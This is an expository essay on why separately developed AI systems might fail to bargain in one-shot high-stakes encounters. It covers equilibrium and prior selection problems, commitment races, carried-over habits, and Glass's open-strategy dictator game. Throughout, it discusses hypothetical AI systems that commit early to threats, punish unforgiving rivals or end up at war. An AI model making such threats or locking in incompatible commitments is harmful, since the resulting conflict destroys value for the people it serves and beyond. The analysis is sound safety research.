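Selection requires repetition, because agents have to make claims, earn payoffs and copy one another many times before a convention forms. Suppose two powerful AI systems from different developers have to divide something of enormous value. They will bargain only once, neither has met anything like the other, and failure could be too destructive for anyone to learn from it. Selection cannot act on this kind of encounter, because none has happened before. It could help only indirectly, through its earlier effects on the two systems or their beliefs.

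### Two ways for well-designed agents to fail

Jesse Clifton described two obstacles to agreement in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020). He treats each developer's choice of agent as a move in a game and assumes that every agent wants exactly what its developer wants, so any failure comes from the bargaining itself. Ideally, the agents would reach an outcome that is good by some standard of welfare, and no developer would gain by switching to a different agent.

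The equilibrium selection problem is that many combinations of agents meet both conditions. Suppose a risk-averse buyer and a risk-neutral seller are dividing the 12 coins again. Developer A trains agents in self-play until they settle on 6 coins each. Developer B's agents settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which gives 4 to the buyer and 8 to the seller. Both divisions are equilibria, and each is fair by a respectable standard. But if A's buyer meets B's seller, they claim 6 and 8, so both get nothing. If B's buyer meets A's seller, they claim 4 and 6, leaving 2 coins unclaimed. Neither developer would discover these failures by testing its agents only with each other, so Clifton concludes that developers cannot judge an agent's safety without considering which other agents it will meet.

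The prior selection problem concerns private information, which one side has about itself and the other cannot see. Suppose one agent demands 2/3 of a prize and announces that it cannot back down. If the responder gives in, it gets 1/3. If it insists on half, it gets nothing when the demander is committed and 1/2 when the demander is bluffing. The responder should therefore give in only if it thinks the chance that the demander is committed is above 1/3.

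Now suppose the demander can commit and believes that the responder puts this chance at 0.5. It expects the responder to give in, so it commits. But the responder puts the chance at 0.2 and insists on half, so both get nothing, although each made the best choice given its prior. A shared prior, even an inaccurate one, would have prevented the clash. If it had been 0.5, the responder would have given in, and if it had been 0.2, the demander would have foreseen a refusal and settled for half.

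Separately built agents have no particular reason to share a prior. Clifton points out that an agent's beliefs may be a complicated property of a neural network, and that other agents' private information is especially hard to learn from observation.

Clifton suggests that developers could build a single joint agent, coordinate on a set of agents, or at least agree on a bargaining procedure for the most dangerous encounters. The procedure would also have to produce a common prior. He proposes that developers agree in advance on how to score beliefs against evidence that both sides can see, and that both agents then use the best-scoring belief. Averaging the agents' reported priors would not work, because the responder would gain by understating its belief that the demander is committed.

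A critic commented that developers who can coordinate this closely might as well deploy one agent, and that the underlying problem is that agents don't know who their partner is. That seems partly right, but an agent may know a lot about its partner and still not know which of several fair divisions the partner expects.

### The race to commit first

Agents that are unsure what others will demand may also have a reason to commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It arises among agents that judge actions solely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would make things worse, and makes threats itself if it expects others to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms. Regardless of clock time, an agent falls behind if it learns of or works out the other's commitment before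 making its own, so even thinking about an opponent can put it at a disadvantage.

In the earlier game with committed and flexible types, an agent expects to do better by committing to demand 2/3 if it thinks the chance that its opponent has committed is below 1/3. In a population, selection reduced the share of committed agents when it rose above 1/3, but a single encounter has no such correction. If both agents put the chance at 0.1, both commit and get nothing.

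This can happen even when neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and they end up at war. In the contract game of Naidu and colleagues, the Nash solution paid the two sides 5 and 60, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution paid them 12 and 20, so each side could sincerely regard the other's proposal as extortion.

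AI systems may become much better than people at proving what they have committed to, for example by letting others inspect copies of them. Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that this could prevent many conflicts but would not eliminate incompatible commitments, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose he considers $5 a fair share of $10, and someone demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander would then get slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, which is less than the fair share, however early the demander committed. The same holds for any demand of d dollars above $5 if he accepts it with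 a probability slightly below 5/d.

This rule limits but does not eliminate the damage when agents disagree about fairness. If the demander thinks $6 is its fair share, about one deal in six fails, and if it thinks $9 is fair, about four in nine fail. The rule also relies on demanders adjusting to how others respond. An opponent could instead commit to punishing anyone whose standard of fairness differs from its own, in the hope that they will adjust. Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well. He is less confident that the first powerful AI systems will be rational in this sense, since their developers may deliberately or accidentally make them respond only to the incentives in front of them.

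### Whether habits from smaller dealings carry over

Even if the two systems had never dealt with each other, selection in training and in smaller dealings with others might have given them bargaining habits that also work when the stakes are large.

Whether a bargaining habit works in a new setting depends on why it succeeded in the old one. Suppose an agent learned to refuse a third of a prize and hold out for half. Each refusal lost it 1/3, but its partner then offered half in every later dealing, a gain of 1/6 each time. The agent came out ahead if more than two dealings followed. In a single encounter, it loses the 1/3 and gains nothing later. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about reputation, which gives people a reason not to hand over their lunch money to a bully. He suspects reputation will restrain AI systems less, partly because they may be able to make more devastating threats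 and be harder to retaliate against.

The habit can still help if the opponent knows about it, since an opponent that expects an offer of a third to be refused has a reason to offer half. But agents that have never met each other's kind may misread each other. Their habits also have to be compatible. The buyer and seller who claimed 6 and 8 coins had incompatible habits, though each habit had worked well at home.

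A large encounter must also resemble the smaller ones in ways that affect the agent's behaviour. Han and colleagues found that the scale of the payoffs alone can change how language models play, so an agent that divides small sums fairly may divide huge ones differently. If it faces a kind of threat that never came up in the smaller dealings, its response is off-path behaviour, which selection may never have tested.

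Shared culture is a better reason for hope. AI systems that learn from the same human writing have probably absorbed similar ideas about promises, threats and equal shares, which people developed over centuries of dealing with strangers. These shared ideas could lead separately built systems to expect the same division. They will help less when the two sides differ in their needs or contributions, because several divisions may then seem fair. The same writing also describes many people who gave in to threats and many who fought ruinous wars.

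Earlier selection can also produce harmful habits, such as spite, which relative rewards can favour. Clifton adds that a system may pick up people's biases when it infers their preferences. He also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one they prefer. Two such agents with different preferred settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

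### Simulating selection in thought

An agent that cannot wait for selection might simulate it by imagining a population of possible opponents, working out which strategies do well, shifting its expectations towards those strategies, and repeating until its expectations settle. Glass (2026) analyses a bargaining game this way in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*.

In an ordinary dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In Glass's version, the dictator has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain language, and the dictator's decision may depend on what the recipient's document says. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and determines whether the dictator's strategy implies sharing or taking. Each pair plays twice, with the roles reversed. Players value v units at log(1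 + v), which gives the following total payoffs to the player on the left.

| Own decision as dictator | Partner shares | Partner takes |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| Take | 7.55 | 4.11 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, except that players can respond to each other's strategies. Glass compares nine strategies, including these three:

- *Mirror* shares with anyone who would share with it.
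- *Cooperation coalition* shares with cooperators, but takes from those who share with exploiters.
- *Chivalry* treats each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares.

Cooperation coalition would take from someone who always shares, because that person also shares with exploiters. Chivalry therefore takes from Cooperation coalition, and Cooperation coalition takes from Chivalry in turn, although both strategies reward cooperation and punish exploitation.

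Write f_i for the share of strategy i in the population and R_i for its average payoff against that population. Glass looks for shares that satisfy

f_i = exp(β × R_i) / Σ exp(β × R_k),

where the sum runs over all nine strategies. We can read this as selection, with β as a measure of how strongly success is rewarded. Glass also reads it as a belief. In this reading, f_i is the probability that an opponent's author will choose strategy i, and β measures how much authors care about payoffs compared with personal considerations that nobody else can predict. A solution is a belief that confirms itself: if all authors hold it and choose accordingly, their choices match it.

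Both readings use the same calculation, so the result depends on the starting point in both. With β = 20, Glass tried 2,000 random starting distributions. About 80 per cent led to an "enforcement" outcome, in which Mirror, Cooperation coalition and a third conditional strategy each have a third of the population. The other 20 per cent led to a "protection" outcome, in which Chivalry survives alongside Mirror and some more trusting strategies, including one that always shares. The initial shares of Chivalry and Cooperation coalition alone predict the outcome 91 per cent of the time. From an even start, Cooperation coalition's average payoff is 0.15 higher than Chivalry's, which with β at 20 makes it about 20 times as common as Chivalry after a single step.

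Almost everyone shares in both outcomes, and total welfare differs by only 0.3 per cent. The danger is that two authors may reason their way to different outcomes. Suppose one expects enforcement and the other protection, and each picks a strategy at random from the mix she expects. Glass's table of decisions implies that at least one would take from the other in about 35 per cent of such pairings.

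Protection is more likely when the stakes are large. If the sum is below about 26 units, enforcement is the only outcome. Above that, protection is also possible, and the share of starting points that lead to it rises with the sum to nearly half. Varied motives make protection less likely. If about 11 per cent of authors care only about total welfare and the rest only about their own payoffs, every starting point that Glass sampled leads to enforcement.

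These results depend on the list of nine strategies, and adding another could change them. Glass points out that no strategy is best against every possible opponent, because some opponent could always recognise that strategy and respond badly to it. Agents with nothing in common may not consider the same list. The results also depend on sharing creating a surplus, which it does here only because each extra unit is worth less than the last.

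Glass's players also have a common referee, a language model. When two Mirrors meet, their rule allows both to share or both to take, and the model chooses sharing. Two other models each agreed with more than 96 per cent of its decisions. Rival agents would have to interpret each other's strategies without a referee, and might have reason to misrepresent their own.

Skyrms had earlier modelled how players might deliberate before a single game. *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulation of his model, explains that a player begins with a probability for each of her options. At each step she works out which options have a higher expected utility than her current mixture, and shifts probability towards them. In Skyrms's model, each player knows the other's starting probabilities and rule for changing them, so each can follow the other's reasoning, and deliberation stops only at a Nash equilibrium.

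If two players deliberate in this way about the three-claim demand game, they reach the same two outcomes as selection did. Both end up claiming 1/2 if they start from equal probabilities. If they begin from the uneven start, with little weight on the fair claim, each ends up claiming 1/3 half the time and 2/3 the other half. If one player reasons from the even start and the other from the uneven one, and each wrongly assumes that her opponent started where she did, the first always claims 1/2 and the second claims 2/3 half the time, so half of their negotiations fail.

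Simulated selection therefore requires the agents to agree on a starting point, which is again the problem of choosing a prior. Both might find it natural to give every option the same probability, but they could still list the options differently.

### Whether bad priors would already have died out

Perhaps agents with bad priors would have lost their resources before they reached such an encounter. Results on betting markets give this argument some support. If an event has a true chance of 0.5, a trader who estimates it at 0.9 falls behind an accurate rival by a factor of 1,000 after about 14 bets on average. A few dozen encounters with a new kind of opponent could therefore eliminate agents who badly misjudge how often such opponents give in.

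Selection among beliefs depends only on the probabilities that agents gave to events that happened. Suppose two agents agree about every opponent they have met, but one thinks a completely new kind of opponent would give in with probability 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.2. Their past bets were the same, so neither has gained on the other, and both priors survive. Experience can test related beliefs, such as how often familiar opponents bluff. How much this reveals about the new opponent depends on how similar it is to the familiar ones, and past encounters have not tested the agents' beliefs about that similarity.

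A short history of selection may even favour reckless agents. Suppose that committing to a large demand doubles an agent's resources with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a clash that destroys 99.9 per cent of them. In the long run, nearly every agent that keeps doing this is ruined, like the bettors who put 90 per cent of their wealth on heads. After five dealings, however, 59 per cent of these agents have avoided a clash and have 32 times their original resources. The most powerful agents at that point could be reckless ones that have been lucky. Selection does not always favour caution, though, since agents that always give in may lose most of their resources to those that don't.

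Selection for survival can also preserve a false belief that benefits its holders, such as the certainty that everyone will accept a third of the prize. If two AI systems have each become powerful with the help of that belief, each will demand two thirds when they meet, and they will fail to agree.

### The dispute over advanced agents' priors

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to overcome bad starting points. He thinks a rational agent should not need to avoid information, and that smart agents will find a way to bargain that gives neither side a reason to try to outsmart the other.

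Sceptics reply that an agent has to use its existing beliefs to decide how long to think before it commits. If it starts out confident that others will yield, it may commit before it has examined that confidence. Sceptics also doubt that greater intelligence makes the problem easier. A stronger Go program beats more opponents, but it is no more likely than a weaker one to beat a copy of itself. More capable bargainers may likewise get better both at cooperating and at gaining an advantage over each other, and it is unclear which ability will grow faster.

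Kokotajlo's position is in between. He expects AI systems to manage at least as well as human societies, which mostly function despite occasional threats and fights, but he considers the risk serious enough to make it one of his main priorities.

Clifton looks for ways to make good outcomes more likely without fully solving bargaining. He wants AI systems and their human overseers to start in a "basin of attraction of good bargaining", where they deliberate well enough to avoid locking in catastrophic commitments early. For example, agents could commit to a further round of bargaining if their initial demands turn out to be incompatible. Glass argues that enforcers with different norms would lose less than a tenth as much from their disagreement if they could punish in proportion to the offence instead of taking everything. These measures reduce the losses from different priors, though a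 further round helps only if both agents agree to take part and then make compatible demands.
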